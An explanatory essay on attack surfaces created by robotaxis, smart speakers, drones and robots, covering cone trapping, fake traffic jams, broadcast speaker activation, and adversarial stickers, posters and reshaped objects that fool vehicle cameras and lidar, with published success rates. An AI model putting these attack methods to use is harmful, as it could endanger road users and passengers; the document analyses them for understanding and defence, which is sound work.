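# How deploying new technologies creates attack surfaces in existing environments

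## Attack surfaces and machines that act on their surroundings

Robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver on board, have made it possible to trap a car with ordinary traffic cones. Cones mark parts of the road that drivers should keep out of. Pranksters have always been able to misplace them, but the damage was small because a driver could steer around a cone or get out and move it. A robotaxi's software treats the ground around a cone as closed, so the car stays where it is if the cones leave no open path. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reported that one man in Denver held cars of the robotaxi company Waymo in place this way in the autumn of 2026.

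More generally, when a machine that senses and acts enters a place that people laid out without it in mind, harmless things there can become means of attack. The risk therefore depends on what is present where the system runs, as well as on the system itself. The same taxi is at much less risk on a fenced test track, where nobody can walk up to it with a cone.

### Three terms from computer security

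In its glossary of security terms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an *attack surface* as every point on the edge of a system, one of its parts or "an environment" where an attacker could try to get in, change something or take data out. For machines that work among people, it helps to define the attack surface as every point where someone can influence the system against the interests of its owner or users, including through its physical surroundings.

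A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can touch. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attacking and the defending side. In the cone example, the attacker is a passer-by who wants the car to stop, knows that it stops for cones, and can touch the road but none of the car's computers. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) also sorts attackers by access. Some have privileged access to stored data or software, some can send signals from a distance, and some have only physical access, so they can move objects near the vehicle or interfere with its exposed sensors. The paper does not assume that one attacker has all three kinds of access. The passer-by has only physical access, the weakest kind, but can still stop the car with a cone.

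Denial of service is an attack that stops a system from doing its job without taking control of it. The familiar case is a website that fails under junk traffic, but NIST's *denial of service (DoS)* entry also includes "the delaying of time-critical operations", where time-critical may mean milliseconds or hours, depending on the service. A taxi that sits still for ten minutes with a passenger inside fits that wording.

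### Why ports and passwords leave out the street

The usual way of measuring an attack surface comes from operating systems. Microsoft's *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* describes reviewing past vulnerabilities, identifying which product feature gave the attacker an opening, and counting the features of that type. For Windows, these include open sockets (network connections on which a program is listening), running services, and files with weak access controls. One limit of this method is that a machine newly deployed on the pavement has no past vulnerabilities to review.

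In 2003 Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, turned such a list into a number. Their general formula makes the attack surface a function of five things: targets and enablers (an enabler is anything the attacker uses on the way to the target), channels, protocols and access rights. The worked version for Windows is a weighted sum over 20 features:

attack surface = channels + process targets + data targets + process enablers

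An open socket adds 1.0 to the total. A service adds 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights, so the most exposed kind of service adds 2.1. By this count, Windows Server 2003 in its default state was far less exposed than Windows NT 4.0 or Windows 2000.

The sum used to measure an attack surface has no term for the system's physical surroundings. Howard and colleagues compare two versions of a system and assume that both run in the same environment and face the same threats, which is sensible for two releases of Windows. But if a driverless taxi moves from a test track to a city centre with the same software, the measured difference is zero, even though its environment and the threats it faces have changed.

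Their formal model covers more than their count does. It defines a channel as any means of passing information from a sender to a receiver, such as from an attacker to a target machine. One type of channel is shared memory, such as a file that one party writes and another reads. A street is much like that file, because anyone can write to it by putting something down, and the car has to read it. Nobody can take away write access to a public road the way an administrator can on a computer.

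Their definition of an attack is harder to apply here. It requires at least one step in which the system's actual behaviour departs from the intended behaviour, and a car that stops at a cone does what its designers intended, so by that definition nobody has attacked it. The behaviour would depart from the intention if the designers meant the car to stop for real roadworks and not for a prank. But then whether the car behaved as intended would depend on who put the cone there and why, which no sensor on the car can detect.

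More recent work on embodied AI (AI systems with a physical body, such as robots and driverless cars) does treat the surroundings as part of the attack surface. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) puts attacks that modify the environment in a separate category from attacks on the neural network. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) links the attack surface to what the machine can do. If a machine plans its movements, an attacker can manipulate its routes and predicted trajectories, and if it has arms, an attacker can target its movement control and its contact with people. On that view, a more capable robot has a larger attack surface, even in the same room.

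### From sensor to motion

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides a self-driving vehicle into perception, planning and control. To find where the surroundings can affect the vehicle, it helps to treat the sensors as separate from perception and to add the vehicle's human helpers after control.

**Sensors.** Cameras record images. Lidar times laser pulses to measure distances and builds a cloud of points in three dimensions. Radar uses radio waves and also measures speed, and ultrasonic sensors use sound to find things close to the bodywork. The sixth generation of Waymo's system has 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radars. Gupta and Passerone compare the weaknesses of the four types, and how much skill and equipment an attacker would need:

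| Sensor | What limits it in ordinary use | What an attacker can attempt | Capability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Poor light, bad weather, something in the way | Printed patterns, false images | Low |
| Lidar | Heavy rain, fog or snow; few returns at long range | Laser pulses that add false points | Medium |
| Radar | Coarse spatial detail | False or replayed radio signals, interference | Medium to high |
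| Ultrasonic | Short range, little information about what the object is | False echoes or interference at close quarters | Low |

The camera gives the richest information about the scene but is also among the easiest sensors to fool. Having several types of sensor helps, but how much depends on how the software combines their data. If it merges the data early, before it can check one sensor against another, an error in one stream spreads into the combined picture of the scene. Merging late keeps each sensor's result separate and easier to cross-check, but loses some of the benefit of reasoning over all the data together.

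**Perception** turns sensor data into a list of objects, signs and lanes, with positions, speeds and labels. Because the data comes from the surroundings, a person who alters them may be able to add an entry to the list, remove one or change a label. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace one such failure through a vehicle. A laser pulse enters the sensor, perception reports an obstacle that is not there, and the planner orders an emergency stop, even though each later stage works correctly on what it receives.

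Some attacks on perception use an adversarial example, which is a small, chosen change to an input that makes a trained model err. A model that labels images learns from a finite set of pictures and divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label. Nobody chose where the borders of those regions run between the training pictures. An attacker searches for a change that pushes an image across the nearest border while a person would still see the same thing. The change may be tiny shifts in every pixel or a visible pattern confined to a small area. Only the pattern is much use on a street, because the attacker can stick a printed pattern on a sign but cannot reach the pixels. The pattern also has to keep working as the distance, angle and light change. The cone is not an adversarial example, because perception correctly labels it as a cone.

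**Behavioural planning** chooses actions such as driving on, stopping or changing lane. The vehicle works out the free space around it and plans a short path through that space as a series of points, each with a position, a heading and a speed. Anything that takes up free space changes the path, even when the vehicle perceives it correctly. An attacker therefore needs only an object and some idea of how the car will respond to it, not a laser or a printed pattern. This can cause semantic denial of service, in which the software runs normally but wrongly decides to stop or to give up a manoeuvre.

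**Motion** is the link where throttle, steering and brakes carry out the plan, and where a wrong value turns into a physical event. Ice, a slope or another car parked against the bumper can affect how the car moves. Feng and colleagues point out that the same perception model can be benign on its own and hazardous once it controls actuators, because the physics can amplify an error before anything corrects it. The chain is also a loop, because braking changes what the sensors pick up next and what the driver behind has to do.

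**Remote assistance.** When a vehicle or robot gets stuck, remote staff can advise it or release it. They rely on the machine's sensors and data connection, so whatever blocks the camera also blocks their view. A driverless service makes little economic sense with one remote helper per car, so when several cars are stuck at once, they have to wait their turn. An attacker standing beside the car can also move the obstacle when the staff find a way round it.

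### Accidents and attacks

Nearly everything in this chain can also go wrong by accident. Cones fall off trucks, and low sun blinds cameras. Engineers have traditionally split the work between two disciplines, safety for random faults and hazards and security for deliberate attacks. The two overlap in machines that move. Feng and colleagues note that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can trigger the same perception failure. The car has to cope with the false obstacle either way, and a repair that handles the reflection may well handle the laser too.

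The expected harm from a machine's failure is the chance that the triggering situation arises, times the chance that the machine fails in it, times the damage done. In an accident, the chance of the situation arising depends on the world at large and is often tiny. An attacker controls that chance and picks a time and place where the damage will be large.

Suppose a certain arrangement of objects makes a car stop wrongly, and cars encounter it by chance once in a million miles. Waymo's cars add about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, so the fleet would make about four such stops a week, spread across many cities and times of day. Most operators could tolerate that. But a person who knows the arrangement could cause four stops at the same junction in one evening. And since cars in a fleet generally run the same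 software, an arrangement that stops one will probably stop the others.

A good record in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence about attacks. It reflects situations in proportion to how often they normally occur, and an attacker can deliberately make rare situations more common. Still, a possible attack is not certain to happen. Attackers have to turn up, spend time and risk being caught on camera, and most people who walk past a robotaxi leave it alone. How often attacks happen depends on people's behavior, which testing the car can't measure.

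### Deployment in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Its service reached 14 cities in early September, when it began to open to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

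The most detailed figures come from California, where the Public Utilities Commission publishes data on driverless rides. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses these data to report that Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides (roughly 357,000 a week) in September, its busiest month in the state. Nearly half of the miles carried no passenger, so nobody in the car could step out and move a cone. Zoox in the United States and Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide in China also have robotaxis.

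Robots outside the car industry are harder to count. Small wheeled delivery robots share pavements with pedestrians in some cities. Robot vacuum cleaners have been common in homes for years, but they can do little more than move across the floor and bump into objects. Household robots with arms, which can carry objects from one room to another, are at a much earlier stage.

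## How a harmless object becomes a threat

An object is a threat only in relation to a system that reads it, follows its instructions, moves it or depends on it. A traffic cone that traps a robotaxi is harmless on an empty road, so how dangerous a cone is depends on the machine, the place and how the machine responds to cones.

*A relational theory of risk* (Boholm and Corvellec, 2011) takes a related view, describing risk as a relationship between a risk object, which threatens, and an object at risk, which someone values. The theory concerns why and how people come to regard something as a risk. But a traffic cone can physically stop a robotaxi whether or not anyone has ever thought of cones as risky, and an attacker does best while nobody has.

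Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards in complex systems. The STPA handbook, as quoted in the Eclipse Foundation's documentation, defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when it coincides with worst-case conditions in the environment. By this definition, the hazard is a car that is stopped in a traffic lane and cannot free itself, and the cone is part of the worst-case conditions, which an attacker can arrange.

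### Harm before and after

Let H₀(o) be the most harm an attacker could do with an object o in a given place before the technology arrived, and H₁(o) the most harm the same attacker could do with it there afterwards. The harm that the deployment adds is

Δ(o) = H₁(o) − H₀(o)

This notation is ad hoc and not a standard of the field.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a human taxi driver loses 1 minute getting out to move the cone, so H₀ is 1 minute. A driverless car waits 15 minutes for help, so H₁ is 15 minutes and Δ is 14 minutes.

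If the same person traps one car on each of ten evenings, the added delay is 10 × 14 = 140 minutes. Trapping all ten at once adds more delay because the cars have to wait their turn for help. Suppose two crews serve the area and each release takes 15 minutes. The first two cars wait 15 minutes, the next two wait 30, and so on, up to 75 minutes for the last two. The waits total 450 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for ten human drivers, so the added delay Δ is 440 minutes.

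For n cars, c crews and s minutes per release, the total wait is roughly s × n × (n/c + 1) / 2. Once stuck cars far outnumber crews, doubling the number of cars roughly quadruples the delay. Human drivers don't have this problem, since each of them brings a pair of hands. (Real fleets will differ a lot from these figures. Remote staff may free one car in a minute, while another has to wait for someone to drive across the city.)

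Δ can also be negative. A robber with a knife can take a taxi driver's cash, but replacing the taxi with a driverless car removes that attack. Because a deployment removes some attacks and adds others, a fair assessment includes both.

H measures what an attacker could do, but not how likely anyone is to try. Calculating it also requires a single unit, and minutes, money and injuries can't be added together. For most objects, it is more useful to ask what an attacker could do than to calculate H.

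### Objects that acquire a meaning

A machine that senses its surroundings has to interpret its readings, so it can give an object a meaning that no person there would.

Google Maps estimates traffic partly from the phones that move along a road. In an interview for Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), the Berlin artist Simon Weckert said he got an idea from a May Day demonstration, where the map showed a huge traffic jam although no cars were nearby. The software had apparently mistaken pedestrians' phones for phones in slow cars. Weckert concluded that the phones would be enough without the people. He borrowed and rented 99 phones, each with its own Google account and SIM card, and pulled them around Berlin in a handcart, and the map showed a traffic jam. According to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award*, turning a street from green to red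 on the map also sends drivers onto other routes, so the cart affected real traffic. Someone else later produced a jam with as few as 20 phones.

Before live traffic maps, a cart full of phones could delay only the people stuck behind it. Now it can also divert drivers who see a false traffic jam on the map, so the harm depends on how many of them follow the map. The number that Weckert diverted is unknown but probably small, since he did it for only one day. A crowd at a demonstration had already produced a false jam by accident, and Weckert copied the effect for his artwork.

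Amazon's Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, wakes when it detects the word "Alexa", whether the word comes from its owner or a television. In January 2017 a presenter in San Diego repeated on air a child's request for a doll's house, including the word "Alexa". BBC News' *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment* reported that the remark woke Echo speakers across the city and that some of them reportedly tried to order the toy.

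The story later grew to include a wave of unwanted doll's house orders, but this seems to be false. The fact-checking site Snopes could not confirm any such order. Its testers found that the device gave the price and needed a spoken "yes" before making a purchase, and Amazon told them the same. So the broadcast probably activated devices but did not confirm any purchases. BBC News noted a similar case from 2014, when an actor saying "Xbox On" in an advert switched on many viewers' games consoles.

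In April 2017, Burger King deliberately activated Google's home speakers with an advert in which an actor asked the device what a Whopper burger was. According to Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017), Google apparently registered the advert's sound clip so that speakers would ignore it, while a person in the room who asked the same question still got an answer. A different recording of the question could presumably have worked until Google blocked that as well.

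### Objects that trigger a cautious rule

Many machines and organisations follow the rule "stop when in doubt". Let p be the chance that a warning sign is genuine, L the loss from ignoring a genuine one, and C the loss from stopping. Stopping is better whenever p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. If L is a thousand times C, it makes sense to stop for any sign with more than a one in a thousand chance of being genuine.

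That rule is good as long as false signs are rare, but it also lets an attacker's sign work even when it is very unconvincing. The object doesn't have to be dangerous, or even look dangerous, as long as no one following the rule can dismiss it. This is how the cone works on a robotaxi, and how an empty box at the roadside can work too.

The same rule applied on a much larger scale at Gatwick Airport, near London, though here a new device endangered an old site, the reverse of the cone case. On the evening of 19 December 2018 a security officer reported two drones, and the airport closed its only runway. New sightings came in each time it prepared to reopen. BBC News' *Gatwick Airport drone attack* reports 30 hours without flights, about 1,000 flights cancelled or delayed, and 140,000 passengers affected. Sussex Police received 129 reports of drones, 109 of them from witnesses they considered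 credible. They investigated and ruled out 96 people, and never found anyone responsible.

There may have been no drone at Gatwick. The security writer Schneier (2018) treated the closure as an attack while it was still going on, in *Drone Denial-of-Service Attack against Gatwick Airport*, but added in January, "Maybe there was never a drone." Nobody gave the police a photograph or video of one. The chief constable said that some of the later sightings may have been of the police's own drone, but the force still maintained that someone had attacked the airport.

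The dispute matters for the criminal case, but much less for explaining why the runway closed. Gatwick's managers closed it because of credible reports, and would have done so on the same reports even if the object in the sky had been a plastic bag. The runway itself was no different from when the airport was built, but flying a machine over it had become easier, so the managers had to take a light in the sky more seriously.

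Airports still halt flights over unconfirmed drone reports. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paused departures at Reagan National Airport in Washington for about 20 minutes after two flight crews reported a drone. ABC News' *Reports of unauthorized drone briefly pause flights operations at DC airport* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether a drone had been there, and that the FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports every month. In October, Nuremberg Airport suspended flights after three pilots reported a suspected drone, but a search with a police helicopter could not confirm it, according to Pandey's *Germany Airport Shuts Down After Three Pilots Spot Suspected Drone Near Runway* (2026).

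Some of the reported drones are real. The Brussels Times' *Luxembourg airport suspends flights due to drone activity, including to Brussels* (2026) describes an overnight closure in September that diverted 17 flights and affected more than 1,800 passengers after unauthorised drones were detected. An airport that ignored unconfirmed reports would eventually ignore a true one. A 20-minute pause is far better than Gatwick's 30-hour closure, but it's hard to know how much of the difference comes from better procedures, because the Gatwick sightings kept recurring for days.

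### Objects that a machine can bring together

Much of the safety in a home comes from distance. Medicines sit on a high shelf, knives lie in a drawer, and the spare key hangs on the inside of the door it opens. These placements work as security measures, though people rarely think of them that way, as long as nothing in the house can move objects on request. A robot with arms can take the medicine down or carry a flame to the curtains.

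A home with 200 movable objects has 19,900 possible pairs (200 × 199 / 2). Nearly all are harmless, but nobody has checked them all, because most of those objects would never have come near each other.

People inside the house could always have combined any two of these objects. For someone outside without a key, H₀ is close to zero. If that person can influence the robot, H₁ is whatever the robot's arms can do. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of 58 attack records and 61 defence records, describes the change that makes this possible, in which robots are going from closed control systems to agents that take in open information and have the authority to act physically.

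The survey also argues that research on attacks should follow the whole chain of causes and not stop at the model's output. This is a fair criticism of much of the evidence for this route. Even if a model agrees in writing to carry the flame, the robot may drop the candle or fail to find the curtains. So far the case rests more on reasoning and experiments than on incidents in people's homes.

Even a machine without arms can become a threat by connecting things that used to be separate. Google's speaker answered the Burger King advert with text from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. According to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*, pranksters soon changed the article to claim that the burger contained "toenails" and "cyanide", before other editors removed the claims and locked the page. The advert, the speaker and the article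 were each harmless enough alone, but connecting them gave strangers who could edit the article a chance to choose what the speaker said in other people's living rooms. In The Decoder, a researcher who co-wrote a Google DeepMind study of AI agents similarly describes the attack surface created by online traps as combinatorial, because attackers can chain different traps together.

### Conditions that a machine depends on

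An attacker may be able to disrupt a robotaxi or robot without putting anything near it, because these machines depend on infrastructure such as electric power, satellite positioning, mobile data and traffic lights. People use these too, but can often manage without them. When a traffic light goes dark, drivers slow down, look at each other and take turns. A car whose designers assumed a working light may have to stop or may need human help, and power failures have already stalled robotaxis. An attacker can therefore use a switch box or a cable to disrupt vehicles that aren't connected to it.

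In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, MIT safety engineer Leveson (2026) argues that most accidents happen because the assumptions behind a system's safety design have changed, whether or not anyone planned the change. She recommends writing down these assumptions during the hazard analysis and then watching for signs that they no longer hold. Her examples come from refineries and chemical plants, so they support the point about robotaxis only by analogy, but the exercise is easy to transfer. Listing everything a car assumes the street will supply would also show what an attacker might take away.

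An attack through a background condition can affect many robotaxis at once. One substation may serve every robotaxi in a district, and perhaps the mobile network that links them to remote staff. An attack on it would make n in the waiting formula large just when the helpers can do least. But such an attack probably takes more effort or skill than one with a traffic cone, since substations have fences and locks. It also disrupts many other people, which gives the authorities more reason to look for the culprit.

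### Is any of this new?

Nails have always threatened tyres. A nail does the same damage to a taxi as to a robotaxi, so H₁ and H₀ nearly cancel out in the formula. A small difference remains because a taxi driver may change the wheel, while a robotaxi waits for a crew. Bricks, spray paint and the eggs that a man in Denver threw at Waymo's cars would also do about the same damage to either. A lot of what people do to robotaxis is ordinary vandalism, so counting all of it as a new kind of attack would be a mistake.

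Another objection is that a car that a cone can trap is a defective product, which the manufacturer should repair. That is right when a small change removes the attack and leaves the product as useful as before. For example, having to say "yes" before a purchase is very little trouble for the owner of a speaker, and BBC News quoted a security expert who recommended adding a four-digit code.

The cone is harder to explain as a defect, because a car that ignored cones would drive into roadworks. Leveson points out that software usually contributes to losses by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a setting where that behaviour is unsafe. On her account, the fault typically lies in requirements that rest on wrong assumptions or leave out some condition in the environment. One can still call that a defect, but then whether a product is defective depends on where it runs and what people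 do there, which is the relational claim again. An unchanged car could become defective overnight because people on one street learned to use cones against it.

The third objection is that people could always misuse objects, and it is true that hoax phone calls were closing airports long before anyone owned a drone. But now there is often no person between the object and the harm. Someone who shouted through a stranger's window for a doll's house would not have got one unless the person inside agreed. The confirmation step on the Echo means that someone has to agree again. Even so, the difference is one of degree, and whether it deserves a new name depends on how large it is in practice.

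A small action can affect many devices or people. One sentence on television reached smart speakers all over San Diego, and a handcart on one street could affect anyone who consulted the map.

Schneier wrote of Gatwick that a drone is cheap and closing an airport for a day is very expensive, and that in many such situations the attack costs far less than either the damage or the defence. The police operation and investigation cost £790,000, and the airport spent about £5 million on anti-drone equipment. But an attack that uses cheap objects can still take a lot of effort. Weckert spent more than a year collecting enough phones for one day in Berlin, and no shop or manufacturer would help. The cone is unusual because it is cheap, easy to find and works immediately.

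An attack is easier to deny when it uses objects that don't look out of place. A cone in the road may have fallen off a truck, and owning a phone is not suspicious. At Gatwick, where no culprit was found, police arrested an innocent couple who lived nearby, released them without charge two days later, and eventually paid them £200,000. Schneier thought that heavy penalties were probably the best defence, but courts can only impose them if the culprit is identified. This is easier for robotaxi operators than for airports, since the cars' cameras may record whoever puts down the cone.

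Identical behaviour across a fleet is probably the change with the least precedent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues, about automated software security in general, that systems built from one family of models behave predictably, which is what an attacker wants. Suppose a trick fools 30% of human taxi drivers. It will fool about 30 out of 100, and trying it on one driver reveals little about the others. Now suppose the trick has a 30% chance of working on a certain version of a car's software, and 100 cars run that version. The average is still 30, but in the simplest case the trick fools either all 100 cars or none, and the attacker can find out which by testing it on one.

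Identical behaviour also helps the defender. Google could stop its speakers responding to the Burger King clip without asking owners to do anything. A robotaxi company that finds a way to counter a trick can send it to every car, whereas a city's taxi drivers would each have to learn it.

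## Objects that change what a vehicle sees

A traffic cone can keep a robotaxi from moving even though the car identifies the cone correctly. An adversarial object, by contrast, is one that someone has made or altered so that a machine misperceives it or its surroundings.

In the best-known example, researchers from four US universities put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in 2017 and showed it to an image model. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports that the model misread the sign in 100% of lab images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. Tech Policy Lab's *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017) reports a rate of 66% for a sticker attack in the lab and 100% for a full-size poster pasted over the sign.

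We can infer little about today's cars from these numbers, mainly because the model was a classifier, which labels a picture of a sign. A car needs a detector, which must find the signs in a whole street scene as well as label them. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) noted that, according to several studies, such altered signs did not yet endanger detectors. Later attacks targeted detectors, and some worked much better.

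### What the attacker optimises

Let s be a detector's confidence that a picture contains a stop sign. To hide the sign, an attacker searches for a pattern δ that makes s as low as possible. But a pattern that works in one picture is nearly useless on a road, where distance, angle and light all change. Between 30 metres and 5 metres away, the sign becomes six times as wide in the camera's image, so detail that is sharp at the end of the approach is a blur at the start. A printer also can't reproduce every colour. The attacker therefore lowers the average confidence over many simulated views:

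minimise over δ: the average over t of s(t(sign + δ))

Each t is one combination of conditions such as distance, angle and light. This method, called Expectation over Transformation, discards patterns that work from only one spot, but the resulting pattern is usually larger or more visible. To make the vehicle detect a false sign, the attacker starts with something that is not a sign and maximises s instead.

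The attacker also needs a model to run the search on. Carmakers don't publish theirs, so the attacker usually tries a transfer attack, which means optimising against a public model and hoping that the result also fools the car.

Averaging over views helps, but a pattern can still work much better at some distances than at others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rebuilt a later version of the sticker attack and tested it outdoors on the kind of model it was designed to fool. The detector missed the stop sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Some laboratory tests are much less like road conditions. The altered signs in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) were A4 prints, far smaller than real signs, and the sample photographs were taken from half a metre away.

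Light, like a sticker, can also make a model misread a sign. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a model read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. They also describe reflective patches that show up only in a car's headlights at night, so anyone who inspects the sign by day would probably miss them.

### Commercial cars and hidden signs

A hiding attack makes a vehicle's perception system miss a real sign. A car that misses a stop sign can enter a junction without slowing. An appearing attack makes the system detect a sign that isn't there. A false 5 km/h limit on a fast road can make a car brake when the driver behind has no reason to expect it.

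Most research has tested these attacks on academic models. Wang and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Irvine, instead tested hiding attacks on four 2023 and 2024 vehicle models from brands that sell well in the US. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one does both), which gave the researchers five functions to attack. They rebuilt three published attacks and optimised each against two public detectors, producing six patterns and 30 combinations of pattern and function. They drove each car past each pattern three times.

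The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two. Its overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

| Car and function | Keeps a detected sign in memory | Patterns that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
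| Car 3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Both successful attacks were against the stop-sign function of the same car, whose speed-limit function resisted every attack. One was the descendant of the 2017 stickers, which had the lowest transfer rate of the three attacks in the original papers (18.9%). The attack with the highest rate (89.8%) had fooled a commercial car in its own paper but failed on all four cars here. Published success rates were therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on which car. The low average success rate is also little reassurance to manufacturers, since an attacker needs only one pattern that works on one popular model.

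Three runs per combination is a small sample, because a pattern that worked 30% of the time would still fail all three runs about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Wang and colleagues point out that every combination gave the same result in all three runs, which suggests that the outcomes were fairly stable. They also note that earlier tests on commercial cars made only one attempt each. More runs would have taken so long that the daylight would have changed.

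They also estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This seems generous, because they added up the sales of five brands although the cars came from only four (the fifth was included to keep the manufacturers anonymous), and they treated one model as representative of its whole brand.

### Sign memory

The low success rate may be partly because many cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, however long that took.

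Memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the pattern has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If the pattern fails once, the car stores the sign, and hiding it afterwards achieves nothing. Memory makes an appearing attack easier, since one false detection is enough.

Suppose a car has m independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack works on each with probability p. Then

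hiding succeeds with probability pᵐ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each one has only a 35% chance of succeeding overall, because it must work at all ten (0.9¹⁰). An appearing attack needs to work only once, so even one that works 10% of the time at each moment has a 65% chance of succeeding (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Real moments are not independent. A pattern that fools a detector at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19 metres too, which brings both results closer to p. Wang and colleagues partly allow for this by measuring the success rate separately for each stretch of the approach. They then raise each rate to a power that depends on how many chances the car has in that stretch, and multiply the results. The number of chances for the whole approach is

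m = d / (v × t)

where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows t, except that one second was enough in the tests. For a car doing 30 mph over 30 metres, m is about 2 if t is one second and about 45 if t is a twentieth of a second. The study averages over that range.

By this measure, several attacks that looked strong are weak. The rebuilt sticker attack hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its system-level score is only 6.6% because it performed poorly at close range. Another method scores 12.4% in its hiding version and 64.2% in its appearing version, both on models it was not designed for.

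The new measure also explains a good part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67%. The original papers mostly measured success over frames or short stretches of road, whereas the commercial test measured it over whole drives past a sign. When Wang and colleagues ran the three hiding attacks on six academic models, with no commercial car involved, average success was 39.1% by the old measure and 12.6% by the new one.

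Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. Car 1 has no memory for stop signs and still resisted all six patterns, while two patterns worked on car 2, which does have memory. The scoring may be part of the reason. An attack counted as a failure if the stop sign appeared on the display before the car passed it, so even a car without memory had to detect the sign only once. Some detectors may also be better than others.

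The low speed of the test probably also made the sign harder to hide. For safety, the cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach takes about 22 seconds at that speed and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so by the study's formula the cars had about six times as many chances to detect the sign as they would on an ordinary street.

Storing detected signs in memory takes few resources and works well against attacks that hide signs, but it preserves false signs too. A manufacturer could require several detections in a row before the vehicle stores a sign. That would block brief fakes, but the vehicle might miss a real sign that a lorry covers for most of the approach.

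### False signs on production cars

If appearing attacks are easier, they should work better on commercial cars, and a newer test suggests they do. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti but register as signs. They drove cars from two leading brands past 60-centimetre posters of these patterns, ten times per scenario, and cleared the sign memory between runs. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a sign that wasn't there, either a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning.

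This doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the cars, signs and attack methods all differ from those in the earlier study. The test also took place on a sunny afternoon. In separate outdoor recordings with a camera set up like those of a self-driving system, the false stop sign registered in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that a car with sign memory would still be fooled at night, since it needs only one detection. The formula supports their argument, but they didn't test the cars at night.

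In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the pattern contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the pattern was likely to appear in daily life, so most people might find the poster odd. But they would have little reason to call the police about a poster on a wall, and the attacker never has to touch a real sign. The attacker could also put the pattern on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt.

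### One object against two sensors

Stickers and posters change how a surface looks but barely change its shape, so they have little effect on lidar. Combining lidar with a camera, known as sensor fusion, therefore seems like a natural defence. If each sensor misses a cone 2% of the time and their misses are independent, both miss it only 1 time in 2,500.

Using both a camera and LiDAR offers less protection if the two sensors don't fail independently. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that an object's shape could make both fail together. Slightly changing the shape of a cone, for example, changes both the points from which laser pulses return and the camera image. The researchers started with a digital model of an ordinary object, moved the points on its surface by about 3 centimetres on average, and searched for a shape that both detectors would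 miss.

The researchers tested a cone, a bench and a toy car in 100 recorded driving scenes, using detectors from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Both detectors in a pair missed the object in 91% to 100% of scenes, depending on the object and the pair. Optimising over different positions helped here too, raising the success rate from about 80% to 96% when the distance to the cone varied. Random dents of a similar size worked in only 8% of scenes, so an ordinary battered cone would seldom have this effect.

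The physical evidence is thinner than these figures suggest:

- **Full size, lidar only.** From a real car, the lidar detector found an ordinary 75-centimetre box in 84 of 99 frames and a specially shaped one in 1 of 108. The researchers then lost access to the car.
- **Miniature, camera and lidar.** On a model road at about one-seventh scale, both detectors missed the shaped cone at 18 of 20 positions. They had found a normal cone at 19 of them.
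- **Whole driving system, simulation only.** A simulated car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the shaped cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

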